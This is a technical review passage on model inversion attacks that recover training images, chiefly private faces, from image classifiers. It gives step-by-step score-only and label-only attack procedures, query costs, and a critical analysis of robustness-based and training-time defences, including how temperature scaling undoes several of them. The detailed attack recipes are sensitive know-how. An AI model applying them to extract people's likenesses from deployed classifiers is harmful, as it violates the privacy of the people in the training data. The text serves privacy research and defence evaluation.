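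Adaptive hill climbing recovered a face in 21 seconds with 230 queries. Computing just one numerical gradient over the 10,304 pixels of an AT&T photograph would take about 90 times as many queries. Fredrikson and colleagues had projected that a complete search using numerical gradients would take 50 to 80 days on their deeper networks.

CVT-MAP-Elites does not save queries for an attacker who wants every face. Dionysiou and colleagues count three queries per image because the search returns 4,000 images, but it uses 250 queries for each of the 40 people. Its six-point lead on faces is also weak evidence. The study tested only three reconstructions per search, so the lead amounts to about four answers, and the volunteers saw five images of each person from CVT-MAP-Elites. The paper also reports inconsistent results for some of the other searches. Its text implies a 70% success rate for plain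 hill climbing on faces, but a chart shows 46%.

As a baseline, volunteers shown the highest-scoring of 20,000 random faces answered correctly 56% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. Much of the success in the table may therefore come from broad resemblances, which are common enough to turn up by chance and sufficient to pick one face out of five.

### An inversion network instead of a search

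Yang and colleagues had avoided searching altogether in 2019, by training a network to turn scores directly into pictures. To recover a picture of each class, their attack works as follows:

1. Submit every picture in a public collection and record the winning class and its score.
2. Train an inversion network to rebuild each picture from that record, with zeros for all the other classes.
3. Give the network a 1 for the target and a 0 for everyone else, and take the picture it produces.

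The first step used 244,306 queries, one for each public picture. The network can then generate images of any number of people without further queries, so the number of queries per person falls as the number of targets grows.

The weakness is in the second step, where training penalises the difference between the rebuilt picture and the original. If the classifier gives many strangers' faces the same label with similar scores, the network minimises the total error by producing an image close to their average. The third step is also difficult because few strangers' faces are likely to have scored 1, so the network has to extrapolate from faces with lower scores.

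Dionysiou and colleagues ran this attack on the AT&T classifier for comparison. In eight published examples, the classifier gave the inversion network's faces scores below 0.02 for the intended person, and gave Deep-BMI's faces scores above 0.9. The difference was smaller with a separate evaluator, which accepted 53% of the inversion network's faces and 61% of Deep-BMI's. The inversion network did better on pixel-by-pixel similarity, but that measure favours blurry averages, which are rarely far from the original at any one pixel. On a harder classifier, trained on 1,000 people from CelebA, Kahla and Chen measured the inversion network's attack accuracy at only 1.67%.

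### Score-only attacks on larger classifiers

The 2022 attack MIRROR extended score-only search to StyleGAN. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks* (2023) describes MIRROR as searching the latent space with a genetic algorithm guided by confidence scores. Such an algorithm keeps a population of latent codes, combines numbers from two high-scoring codes into a new one, changes some of them at random, and carries the best codes into the next round. Li and colleagues count 100,000 queries for MIRROR's initial pool of random faces and 20,000 more for each target. The same pool can be used for every target because the classifier returns a score for every person on each query.

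A powerful generator also gives the search more ways to go wrong. Liu and colleagues found that a gradient-free search over StyleGAN2's second list of numbers, the one Plug and Play adjusts, could drift away from the values that normally produce faces. The target classifier gave the resulting images high scores but an evaluator did not, so the search had again produced fooling images, this time inside the latent space.

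To avoid this problem, Liu and colleagues searched over the original code. StyleGAN2 then converts the code into the second list, which keeps that list within its normal range, and the search has 512 numbers to adjust instead of 7,168. Their optimiser, CMA-ES, draws codes from a bell-shaped distribution and repeatedly shifts and stretches the distribution towards the codes that did best. MIRROR searches over the second list but limits how far each number can move from its average across random faces.

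*Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks* uses a program that learns from the scores how to move through the latent space. This takes about 80,000 queries per person, according to Li and colleagues. *PPO-MI* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning, but with a different training algorithm, and reports better query efficiency.

Li and colleagues reduced the cost much further with an attack they call SMILE, which moves most of the search onto the attacker's computer:

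1. Generate 2,500 random faces, submit them, and record all the scores.
2. Take a face recogniser trained on other people and retrain its last two layers to predict those scores. The result is a substitute for the target.
3. Attack the substitute using exact gradients, which costs no queries.
4. Use the resulting face as the starting point for a gradient-free search on the real target, with about 1,000 queries.

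The second step is difficult because random faces are spread very unevenly over the private classes. When Li and colleagues submitted 20,000 generated faces to a classifier of 8,631 people, 65.9% of those people were never the top match. Doubling the number of faces helped little, because most of the new ones matched people who already had many. SMILE therefore trains three versions of the final layers together, encourages their outputs to differ, and gives more weight to faces whose top match rarely appears among the ten highest scores.

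The substitute was still a poor copy, correctly identifying only about 20% of real photographs of the private people in one test with 2,500 faces. But the attack did well, presumably because the third step only has to supply a good starting point. The table compares attack accuracy on two public face classifiers, both with generators trained on FFHQ.

| Attack | Access | Queries, one person | Queries, 50 people | ResNet-50, 8,631 people | SphereFace, about 10,600 people |
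|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug and Play | white-box | 24,000 | 995,000 | 97.96% | 59.18% |
| MIRROR, gradient version | white-box | 120,000 | 1.1 million | 81.63% | 73.47% |
| MIRROR, genetic version | score-only | 120,000 | 1.1 million | 44.90% | 22.45% |
| Reinforcement learning | score-only | 80,000 | 4 million | 63.27% | 16.33% |
| SMILE | score-only | 3,500 | 52,500 | 68.71% | 48.30% |

At $0.001 a query, SMILE would cost $3.50 per person and MIRROR $120. The best white-box attack, which uses exact gradients, still beat SMILE by 25 to 29 points on these two classifiers.

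These accuracy figures also depend on evaluators trained on the private photographs. Li and colleagues found that the evaluator used for the reinforcement-learning attack accepted, with high confidence, some seriously distorted images of people from another collection, VGGFace.

### Finding the middle of a class from labels

With label-only access, the attacker has no score to follow. Kahla and Chen used the distance to the edge of the class instead. They reasoned that a face near the edge could easily belong to someone else, while a face deep inside the class should be more typical of the target. Their attack, BREP-MI, looks for the latent code with the most room around it:

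1. Generate random faces until the classifier gives one of them the target's name.
2. Pick 32 random points on a sphere of radius 2 around that face's code, and submit the face for each point.
3. If some of the faces get another name, average the directions that led to them and move the code the opposite way. Undo the move if the new face is no longer labelled as the target, and repeat step 2 with new points.
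4. If all 32 faces get the target's name, save the code, enlarge the radius by 30% and return to step 2.
5. Stop after 1,000 failed attempts at one radius, and return the last saved code.

The direction of each move is

(1/N) · (Φ₁u₁ + … + Φ_N u_N),

where u₁ to u_N are the N sampled directions, and Φ is 0 for a face that keeps the target's name and −1 for one that loses it. Suppose the code has two numbers and the attacker tests four directions: right, up, left and down. If the faces to the right and above lose the name, the sum is −(1, 0) − (0, 1), and dividing by 4 gives (−0.25, −0.25). The code moves left and down, away from both.

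This resembles the random-direction gradient estimate but uses yes-or-no answers instead of slopes. For a linear classifier, Kahla and Chen proved that the average direction approaches the true gradient's direction as the radius grows. For a network with bounded curvature, they predict that a larger radius helps only up to a point, because the classifier's behaviour far from the current code is a poor guide to the gradient at that code.

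Their measurements followed that pattern. They attacked 300 people in a CelebA classifier, and the attack accuracy of the codes that passed the test at each radius was 23% at a radius of 2, 72% at 7.4, 80% at 12.6 and 70% at 16.3. Only a fifth of the searches reached 16.3, so the decline there had little effect on the overall result of 75.67%. An attacker could not have stopped at the best radius, because finding it takes real photographs of the target or an evaluator.

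Kahla and Chen compared BREP-MI with two white-box attacks, GMI and the later attack by Chen and colleagues.

| Private faces | Generator trained on | GMI (white-box) | Chen and colleagues (white-box) | BREP-MI (label-only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CelebA | 32.00% | 82.00% | 75.67% |
| PubFig83 | PubFig83 | 24.00% | 62.00% | 66.00% |
| FaceScrub | FaceScrub | 19.00% | 48.00% | 35.68% |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 9.00% | 48.33% | 46.00% |
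| PubFig83 | FFHQ | 28.00% | 88.00% | 80.00% |
| FaceScrub | FFHQ | 12.00% | 60.00% | 39.20% |

BREP-MI beat GMI in every row while using far less information. Like the attack by Chen and colleagues, it favours codes whose neighbours also belong to the target, so it is less likely than GMI to settle on a code that scores high by accident.

The score-only inversion network by Yang and colleagues never exceeded 4% in these tests. Even so, the best score-only attack should always be at least as good as the best label-only one, because an attacker who receives scores can read off the labels and run BREP-MI.

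Kahla and Chen put the number of queries at 10,000 to 16,000 per person. That figure apparently excludes the 1,000 failed attempts that trigger the stopping rule. Each attempt uses at least 32 queries, so these would add at least 32,000.

### Training a substitute from labels

*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023) introduced LOKT, which uses its queries to train substitutes for the target model. It uses the labels that the target assigns to generated faces to train a generator that produces faces for a requested class, and trains substitute classifiers alongside it. The attacker has the substitutes' parameters, so can run an ordinary white-box attack on them. SMILE later took a similar approach, but it trains its substitute on full lists of scores, which contain some information about people who are never the top match.

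BREP-MI and LOKT can attack a person only once the classifier has labelled at least one generated face as that person. This is manageable with 1,000 classes but not with many thousands. After Li and colleagues generated 40,000 random faces, more than half of the 8,631 people in their classifier still had no face labelled as them. They suggest that a label-only attacker with a small budget should attack whoever is easiest to reach.

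Some people are easier to target than others, whichever generator the attacker uses. Li and colleagues took 2,500 faces from a CelebA generator and 2,500 from an FFHQ generator, then listed the 300 names the classifier gave most often to each set. The two lists shared 47 names, compared with about 10 expected by chance. An average success rate can therefore obscure large differences in risk between the people a classifier is trained to recognise.

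### The public data behind each attack

All of these attacks rely on public images as well as queries. BREP-MI trains its generator on photographs of other people, and the results of Kahla and Chen suggest that the variety of these photographs can matter more than their similarity to the private ones. With a generator trained on the 33 public people in PubFig83, BREP-MI reached 66% accuracy on the private faces in that collection. Training on the much larger FFHQ collection raised this to 80%, even though its photographs come from a different source. On CelebA, which already had 9,177 public people, switching to FFHQ lowered accuracy from 76% to 46%.

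SMILE also depends on the public faces used to train its generator. Its accuracy against ResNet-50 was 68.71% with FFHQ and 44.22% with CelebA. It also needs a face recogniser already trained on labelled photographs of other people.

To test the effect of mismatched public data, Dionysiou and colleagues attacked the digit classifier with a generator trained on Fashion-MNIST clothing images. The search reached a score of 0.9999 for all ten digits, but none of the images looked like the intended digit. A practical search through a generator can therefore produce fooling images, just as a pixel search can.

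Attacks without any example images do exist, such as GAMIN by Aïvodji and colleagues, but they have worked less well.

### Hiding small changes from the attacker

*Robust Privacy* (2026) proposes a way to block these searches at the interface. For each query, the service makes up to 100 copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common label. This technique, called randomised smoothing, makes the label less sensitive to small changes in the image. Unlike rounding the scores, it also affects an attacker who uses only labels.

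The researchers ran BREP-MI against a CelebA classifier, targeting 100 people. They compared smoothing with differentially private training and with an interface that sometimes returns a wrong label on purpose. In the table, σ is the strength of the noise added to each copy.

| Protection | Classifier accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
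| Smoothing, σ = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |
| Differentially private training, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| Differentially private training, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Wrong label for 5% of queries | 95.4% | 71% |

At σ = 0.1, smoothing reduced attack accuracy to 4%. Deliberate label errors had little effect, probably because BREP-MI can try up to 1,000 times at each radius. If each label has a 95% chance of being left unchanged, all 32 labels around a code deep inside the class will be correct about 19% of the time, so one of those tries will usually pass.

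The differentially private classifiers had values of ε above three million, at which the formal guarantee provides no meaningful protection. The comparison therefore shows how noise during training affected this attack, but it is little evidence about differential privacy as a guarantee. The unprotected classifier's perfect accuracy suggests that the test photographs may have been among its training images. If so, smoothing could reduce accuracy more on new photographs than it did in this test.

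*Robust Privacy* attributes the protection to a zone around each image in which the label provably stays the same. The radius of this zone is

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where p_A is a lower limit on the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, p_B is an upper limit on the share for any other label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function (unrelated to the Φ in BREP-MI). With σ = 0.05, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is about 0.116. Spread evenly over 12,288 pixel values between 0 and 1, that is a change of about 0.001 each, or a quarter of one brightness level.

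BREP-MI changes the latent code by at least 2 units, which almost certainly changes the face by much more than 2 units. Most of its test faces should therefore fall outside the zone covered by smoothing's guarantee. Attack accuracy does drop, but the guarantee does not explain the drop. Smoothing may instead lower accuracy by changing which generated faces the classifier labels as the target.

An attacker might also get around smoothing by training a substitute. *Robust Privacy* reports a separate CIFAR-10 test in which an attacker trained a copy of a smoothed classifier from its labels. The copy lost accuracy mainly when the smoothed classifier did, and the paper concludes that smoothing is not designed to stop such copying. LOKT inverts this kind of copy, but the inversion experiments in *Robust Privacy* covered only BREP-MI.

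## Classifiers trained to withstand small adversarial changes

In the attacks described so far, the recovered images became clearer when the attacker brought more knowledge to the search. They can also become clearer when the classifier is trained for adversarial robustness, the ability to keep its prediction when an adversary changes the input slightly. A pixel-space search that returns noise from an ordinary network can return a recognisable object from a robust one.

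### Training against the worst nearby image

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L(θ, x, y), where y is the correct label of image x. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst image close to x:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Δ is the set of changes the adversary may make, such as all those that move no pixel by more than ε. The developer repeats two steps:

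1. Hold the weights fixed and follow the gradient with respect to the image for a few steps, to raise the loss. If the image moves further than Δ allows, pull it back.
2. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, under its original label.

Step 1 is a short fooling search. Nguyen and colleagues had also retrained networks on images that fooled them, but they collected the images before retraining and put them in a separate class. Adversarial training generates new fooling images against the current weights throughout training, and each image keeps the label of the photograph it was made from.

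A linear classifier with two classes shows why this discourages the use of features that people cannot see. Suppose that at pixel i, a typical image of either class differs from the midpoint between the classes by m_i, and that every weight has the right sign. The average margin in favour of the correct class is then the sum of |w_i| m_i over all pixels. An adversary who can change each pixel by ε reduces the margin to

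Σ |w_i| (m_i − ε).

A faint pattern of 10,000 pixels with m_i = 0.01 and weights of 0.01 adds 1 to the margin in ordinary training, but subtracts 4 under an attack with ε = 0.05. A bold patch of 100 pixels with m_i = 0.5 and weights of 0.1 adds 5 in ordinary training and still adds 4.5 under the same attack. Adversarial training therefore shrinks the weights on the faint pattern and keeps those on the patch. Deep networks have no such simple formula, but adversarial training pushes them in the same direction.

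### Drawing objects with one robust classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained one robust ResNet-50 for each dataset and used its gradients to generate images. They started from a random image x₀ and minimised the classification loss for the target class while staying within a fixed distance of x₀. They used no smoothness penalty, blurring or generator.

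| | CIFAR-10 | Nine broad ImageNet groups | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change during training | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Largest change when drawing | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Steps when drawing | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Each distance is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a distance of 3 on ImageNet is equivalent to changing every value by about two of the 255 brightness levels, and a distance of 40 is equivalent to changing every value by about 26. Training against tiny changes had therefore made the gradient useful at much larger distances.

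Randomly chosen results showed varied, recognisable objects, although the ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate. Santurkar and colleagues also calculated the Inception Score, which is higher when a separate network labels the images confidently and the set covers many classes. Their ImageNet images scored 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading generator at the time, and 331.9 for real photographs. Their CIFAR-10 images scored 7.5, below BigGAN's 9.22. Their ImageNet images had a much worse Fréchet inception distance than BigGAN's (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). They suggested that their images are in effect adversarial examples, which often transfer to other networks, so the Inception Score may overstate the quality of the images.

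An inversion attacker could not copy the procedure exactly, because it relied on real images of the target class. The researchers fitted a normal distribution to those images and drew each starting image from it, so the starting image already contained typical colours and a rough layout. Another experiment in the paper, which is closer to an attack, started from photographs of other classes and allowed changes of up to 300. The results still came to resemble the target class, so the classifier must have supplied much of the content.

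A robustly trained classifier may still rely on something other than the object itself. One such classifier, trained to tell horses from zebras, apparently associated horses with blue sky, and following its gradient did not turn zebras into convincing horses. Similarly, a face recogniser could rely on a hat or the background.

### The same search on ordinary and robust networks

In *Robust or Private?*, Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) tested how robust training affects privacy. They attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers: an ordinary VGG16, an ordinary wide residual network, and a wide residual network trained to withstand changes of up to 10 brightness levels per pixel. Their accuracies on validation images were 82.2%, 84.9% and 78.5%, respectively.

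The attack started from a plain grey image and followed the gradient of the target logit, constrained only to valid pixel values. It produced sharp lines, checkerboards and repeated fragments of the object on the ordinary networks, but a single animal or vehicle that stood out from its background on the robust network.

This result weakens Shokri and colleagues' explanation for their failure on CIFAR-10, that the images within each class were too varied. The robust network had learned the same classes, and the search still returned something recognisable.

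In the search for a bird, the ordinary residual network classified the image as a bird after 3 steps, and the robust one after 1,136. By the end, the bird logit had reached 150 on the ordinary network and 44 on the robust one, although training photographs averaged only 11 on the ordinary network and 7 on the robust one. Mejia and colleagues then ran the robust network's recognisable bird through the ordinary network, which gave it a logit of 21. That was higher than for a typical photograph but far lower than for the ordinary network's own meaningless image, so a better optimiser would not have helped.

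They also tried to measure how much the images revealed about the training set. For each reconstruction, they found the training photograph with the most similar features in the target network's last convolutional layer, then measured the pixel distance between the two.

| | Ordinary VGG16 | Ordinary residual network | Robust residual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity to the nearest photograph (maximum 1) | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
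| Pixel distance from that photograph | 132.5 | 97.1 | 82.4 |

The robust network did better than the ordinary residual network on both measures, but the measures are weak. VGG16 had both the highest similarity and the largest distance, and Mejia and colleagues concluded that its features hardly distinguish images within a class. The study also used each network to score its own reconstructions, without volunteers or a separate evaluator. The pictures themselves are the clearest evidence, but they come from only one fully trained robust network.

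Working from coarse to fine made the ordinary networks' images much clearer but did little for the robust network's. This makes sense if robust training and the coarse-to-fine method remove the same fine patterns. Even the robust network's images lacked some details. Logos on planes, for example, appeared only as blurred lines. The sea behind boats and the road under trucks did appear, because nearly all the training photographs of those classes had them.

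### Why robust gradients look like images

Peng and colleagues had found that only 2% to 3% of an ordinary face classifier's squared gradient lies along the surface of realistic images. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connected this share to robustness. They split a small random change u into a part along the surface and a part u_off that leaves it. A classifier is off-manifold robust if u_off accounts for little of its response:

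average of [f(x + u_off) − f(x)]² ÷ average of [f(x + u) − f(x)]² ≤ ρ.

Here f is the output for one class and ρ is a small number. For very small changes, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately g · u, where g is the gradient. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the average of (g · u)² is σ²‖g‖², and for u_off it is σ²‖g_off‖². The ratio is therefore

‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²,

which is the share of the squared gradient that leaves the surface. A classifier that ignores unrealistic changes must have a gradient made up mostly of realistic ones, so an attacker who follows it adds image content instead of speckle.

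Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, so the theorem does not explain why such training should lower this ratio. Srinivas and colleagues argue from a related method that adds a penalty λ‖g‖² to the training loss, which splits into λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖². Reducing g_on, the part along the surface, makes it harder to tell real photographs apart, while reducing g_off, the part that points off the surface, does not raise the classification loss on the training images. Training should therefore remove g_off first. They acknowledge that this is not a rigorous proof.

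Their experiments support it. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several robust methods, and estimated the surface with an autoencoder. With little or no robust training, the networks responded more to changes that left the surface than to changes along it. As training strength increased, the response to off-surface changes fell while the response to changes along the surface stayed about the same. Eventually both fell, and accuracy dropped sharply. The gradients looked most like image content at an intermediate strength, judged by their similarity to a diffusion model's gradients. Peng and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in attack accuracy when they increased alignment directly.

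The theory also fits the faces recovered from softmax regression. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a linear model whose weights are sums of training images ignores any change at right angles to all of those images. But softmax regression is not robust to small adversarial changes, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed on MNIST. Adversarial robustness is therefore only one way to get a recognisable image.

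These measurements concern small changes to real photographs, whereas an inversion search may start from a grey image, far from any photograph. The starting point still matters for a robust network. When Mejia and colleagues started from random noise, the birds lost detail, presumably because static has little effect on a robust classifier's output, so the search does little to remove it.

### Predicting leakage from robustness

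In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) looked for the same relationship in defended face classifiers. They compared 18 networks trained on FaceScrub or CelebA. Four were undefended, and the rest each used one of three defences. MID and BiDO penalise statistical dependence between the input and the network's internal features. TL-DMI starts from a network trained on public images and retrains only its later layers on the private faces.

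They attacked each network with Plug and Play and fitted the formula

log(μ / (1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂R₁ + β₃R₂ + β₄R₃,

where μ is the expected attack accuracy and A is the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images. R₁, R₂ and R₃ are its accuracies when an adversary may change each pixel value by up to 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001. The fit had a pseudo-R² of 0.952, where 1 would be perfect, and an average error of 4.2 percentage points. Networks that were easier to fool leaked less. With a different attack, IF-GMI, the pseudo-R² was 0.837.

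These figures describe how well the formula fits the 18 networks used to choose its five coefficients, so they probably overstate how well it would predict leakage from new networks. The networks also covered a narrow range of robustness, from fragile to extremely fragile. Even the largest of the three changes is less than one brightness level, and at the usual test size of 8 levels, practically every network's accuracy was zero.

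Torp and colleagues also conclude that accuracy on unaltered images, A, adds little to the prediction. Part of the reason may be that R₃ already contains much of the information in A, because accuracy barely changed under such a minute alteration for most of the networks.

The relationship did not hold for defences that work by disrupting the attacker's gradients, but Smith and colleagues later used stronger attacks to extend it to many of these defences.

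### Pushing a network towards invisible features

To test whether non-robust features cause the drop in leakage, Torp and colleagues reversed adversarial training. Their method, anti-adversarial training (AT-AT), minimises

average of [ L(θ, x, y) + λ · min over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y′) ],

where y′ is a randomly chosen wrong label. For a photograph of one actor, the developer finds an almost invisible change that makes the current network see another actor, then trains the network to give the altered picture that other name. Ilyas and colleagues had built a whole training set from such relabelled pictures. AT-AT makes them during training and mixes them with ordinary examples, because invisible features alone were not enough for accurate face recognition.

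Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub and randomly assigned five to use the extra term. Attack accuracy was 84% without it and 6.5% with it. The average FaceNet distance from the private photographs also rose from 0.79 to 1.22, so the result does not rest on the usual evaluator alone. The table compares their main AT-AT network with other ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub.

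| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Attack accuracy | Accuracy, changes up to 0.0005 | Accuracy, changes up to 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 96.0% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 78.0% | 84.7% | 92.3% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 77.0% | 92.8% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% |
| AT-AT | 93.9% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 11.9% |

(The last two columns use a different set of images, which is why one figure exceeds the accuracy on unaltered images.)

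The AT-AT network recognised faces almost as well as the ordinary one, so its low leakage did not come from failing to learn the task. But an adversary could make it fail on 88% of images with changes of less than 1/300 of a brightness level.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the extra term reduced attack accuracy, but weaker evidence about how. The term may have replaced visible facial features with invisible ones, as Torp and colleagues argue, or made the remaining facial information harder for this attack to use. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.15 did not show which explanation is right, since attack accuracy stayed between 4.9% and 9.9% with no steady trend. The protection also varied. For a DenseNet-169 trained on CelebA, IF-GMI still reached 38.9% accuracy, down from 82.0% without the term.

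The rival explanation is that leakage depends on how much a network has stored about its training images. In one experiment relevant to this explanation, Torp and colleagues deleted the same 97.8% of pixels from every FaceScrub photograph before training a ResNet-152. Attack accuracy was still 59.2%, close to the 63.4% for a network of similar accuracy trained on complete photographs. The network had evidently learned enough about each face from the remaining pixels for the generator to fill in the rest.

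They also trained networks to memorise faces with shuffled names, and the attack failed. This result is less persuasive because each shuffled class contained photographs of many people, so there was no single face to recover.

### The classifier's part in the noise

When Mejia and colleagues changed the classifier but not the search, the noise largely disappeared. Unrecognisable images are therefore due partly to the attacker's weak prior and partly to the features the classifier uses. Robust training leaves fewer unrealistic components in the gradient, whereas a generator blocks most of them before they reach the image.

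For developers, protecting a classifier against adversarial changes can conflict with protecting it against inversion. Adversarial training makes the classifier harder to fool, but it can also let an attacker who has the weights recover recognisable images without any example pictures. A network trained to rely on features people cannot see is harder to invert, but it remains easy to fool. Torp and colleagues also cite earlier findings that robust networks are often more vulnerable to membership inference and model extraction.

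The conflict may depend on the attacker's access. *Robust Privacy* proposes smoothing that makes a service's answers more stable, and this smoothing reduced the success of a label-only attack. But in experiments by Srinivas and colleagues, randomised smoothing also made gradients look more like images, so it might help an attacker who has the weights.

It is less certain how far robust training exposes private faces. The 2019 experiments used objects and animals. Torp and colleagues experimented on faces, but they searched through a generator and did not include adversarially trained networks. Smith and colleagues attacked such networks and found that they leaked less than an undefended one when measured with the standard evaluator, but more when measured with an adversarially trained evaluator.

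## Defended face classifiers and the difference between privacy and a failed search

If an attack recovers a person's likeness, the classifier has leaked it. A failed attack may mean that the classifier holds too little information about that person's face, that the search missed information that is there, or that the evaluator rejected a good likeness. Smith and colleagues therefore treat measured leakage as a lower bound, which a better attack can only raise.

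The distinction matters to anyone who publishes a defended classifier, because an attacker cannot recover information that the weights do not contain but can easily change the settings of a search that stalls. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues asked why several defences stop the standard attack, and Smith and colleagues changed the attack to test whether such defences still held. Both studies mainly used Plug and Play, which follows exact gradients through a ready-made face generator.

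### Four ways of training against inversion

These defences change how the developer trains the network, so they are meant to work even if the attacker has the weights.

- BiDO penalises each layer for depending on the input image and rewards it for depending on the correct label. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Bilateral Dependency Optimization*.
- MIDRE, which Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion*, covers a square of every training photograph, with a new size and position each time.
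- Negative label smoothing sets the training target for the correct person slightly above 1 and everyone else's slightly below 0. It comes from Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*.
- Input Mixup blends two training photographs and their labels in the same proportion, so a picture that is 70% one person and 30% another has labels of 0.7 and 0.3.

For BiDO, the developer minimises

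L + λ_x Σ d(X, Z_j) − λ_y Σ d(Z_j, Y),

where L is the ordinary training loss, X the image, Z_j the values in layer j, Y the label and d a measure of statistical dependence. The first sum is meant to remove details that an attacker could exploit, and the second to keep what the network needs to tell people apart. Tran and colleagues also explain MIDRE by missing information, because the network never trains on a complete photograph. In one of their tests, a square covering 40% of each photograph cut attack accuracy from 88.67% to 27.75%, and the classifier became slightly more accurate.

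If the network lacked the information, the protection would last, but there are reasons to doubt this explanation. MIDRE's erased square moves, so the network eventually sees every part of a face. Torp and colleagues' network still leaked heavily after training on photographs with nearly all their pixels deleted.

### High scores for strangers

Negative label smoothing shows how training can disrupt a search without removing information. It replaces the usual target of 1 for the correct class with

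y_c = 1 − α + α/C,

and the usual target of 0 for every other class with α/C. C is the number of classes and α is negative. With three classes and α = −0.3, the targets are 1.2, −0.1 and −0.1. No confidence score can reach 1.2, so training keeps pushing the correct logit further above the others, even for photographs that the network already classifies with near certainty.

Struppek and colleagues illustrated the effect with a small network that sorts points on a plane into three classes. Their attack started from a point in one class and followed the gradient until another class scored 95%. Against an ordinary network, it took 763 steps and ended 3.23 units from the nearest training point. With positive label smoothing, which sets the correct target below 1, it took 3,113 steps but ended 0.65 units away. With negative smoothing, it reached 95% after 53 steps, close to the boundary between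 the classes and far from the training data. On FaceScrub, negative smoothing cut Plug and Play's attack accuracy from 94.3% to 14.3%, while the classifier's own accuracy fell from 94.9% to 91.5%.

Zhang and colleagues found the same overconfidence in networks trained with BiDO and MIDRE. They showed each network faces of people outside its training set and averaged the highest score it gave to any name. The table gives their results for ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub.

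| Training | Accuracy on real photographs | Average top score on strangers | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.39% | 0.42 | 85.93% |
| BiDO | 92.54% | 0.60 | 49.40% |
| MIDRE | 90.60% | 0.88 | 23.33% |
| Negative label smoothing | 92.21% | 0.90 | 16.00% |
| BiDO+ | 93.21% | 0.22 | 52.39% |
| Input Mixup | 94.64% | 0.27 | 10.93% |

On a defended network, a generator search can stall at a near-perfect score for the target while the image still shows someone else's face. Zhang and colleagues call this premature saturation. They mapped the target's score across a two-dimensional slice of the generator's latent space. On the ordinary network, only a small area around the target scored highly. On the defended networks, large areas that produce other people's faces also scored highly, and the search ended in one of them.

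They also trained eight versions of each defence at different strengths. Versions that assigned higher confidence to strangers' faces leaked less, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.96. But a stronger defence might raise confidence and reduce leakage for separate reasons. A better test is to change the confidence without changing the weights.

### Softening the scores of a defended network

Temperature scaling does this by dividing every logit by a number T before the softmax step. If one of two classes leads by 10, its score is 0.99995. With T = 5, the lead shrinks to 2 and the score to 0.88. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network's predictions don't change.

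When Zhang and colleagues raised T from 4 to 35 on defended networks, the average top score on strangers fell from 0.90 to 0.37 and attack accuracy rose from 29% to 84%. (The paper's introduction gives the starting accuracy as 24%, but its detailed results give 29%.) When they sharpened an ordinary network's scores, its average top score on strangers rose from 0.38 to 0.94 and attack accuracy fell from 90% to 56%.

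This is strong evidence that the defended weights still contained recognisable likenesses. Anyone who has the weights can divide the logits by 35, so a developer cannot count on overconfidence to keep those likenesses private.

It is less certain how the softer scores helped the attack. Plug and Play's default loss first divides the logits by the sum of their absolute values. Logits of 12, 1 and −1 become 0.86, 0.07 and −0.07, and halving them first gives the same result, so temperature has no effect on this loss or its gradient. If Zhang and colleagues kept the default loss for this test, as they did in their main experiments, temperature could have affected only the choice of starting and finished faces, which depends on softmax scores. That seems unlikely to explain a rise of 55 points. In an earlier test, Struppek and colleagues used an ordinary network to choose the starting faces for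 a search on a negatively smoothed network, and attack accuracy was still only 17%.

Overconfidence is not the only obstacle to the attack. At T = 35, the defended networks were slightly less confident about strangers than the ordinary one, yet they leaked less (84% against 90%). BiDO+, a later version of BiDO that also trains on faces of strangers, lowers the average top score on strangers from 0.60 to 0.22, but attack accuracy rises by only three points. Most of BiDO's resistance to this attack must therefore come from something other than overconfidence.

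### The cost to face recognition

A face recogniser at a door usually turns away strangers by rejecting any face whose top score is below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that each network accepted 95% of photographs of known people, then counted the strangers who passed. The ordinary network let in 19.44% of them, BiDO 23.00%, MIDRE 27.80% and negative label smoothing 97.55%.

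The effect on how well a classifier rejects strangers therefore varies a great deal between defences. An operator who switched to BiDO or MIDRE and kept the old threshold could admit many more strangers, but resetting the threshold would reverse most of that increase. With negative label smoothing, a threshold that accepts 95% of known people is useless for excluding strangers. Over all possible thresholds, though, this network separated strangers from known people about as well as the ordinary one. An operator willing to turn away somewhat more known people could still exclude most strangers.

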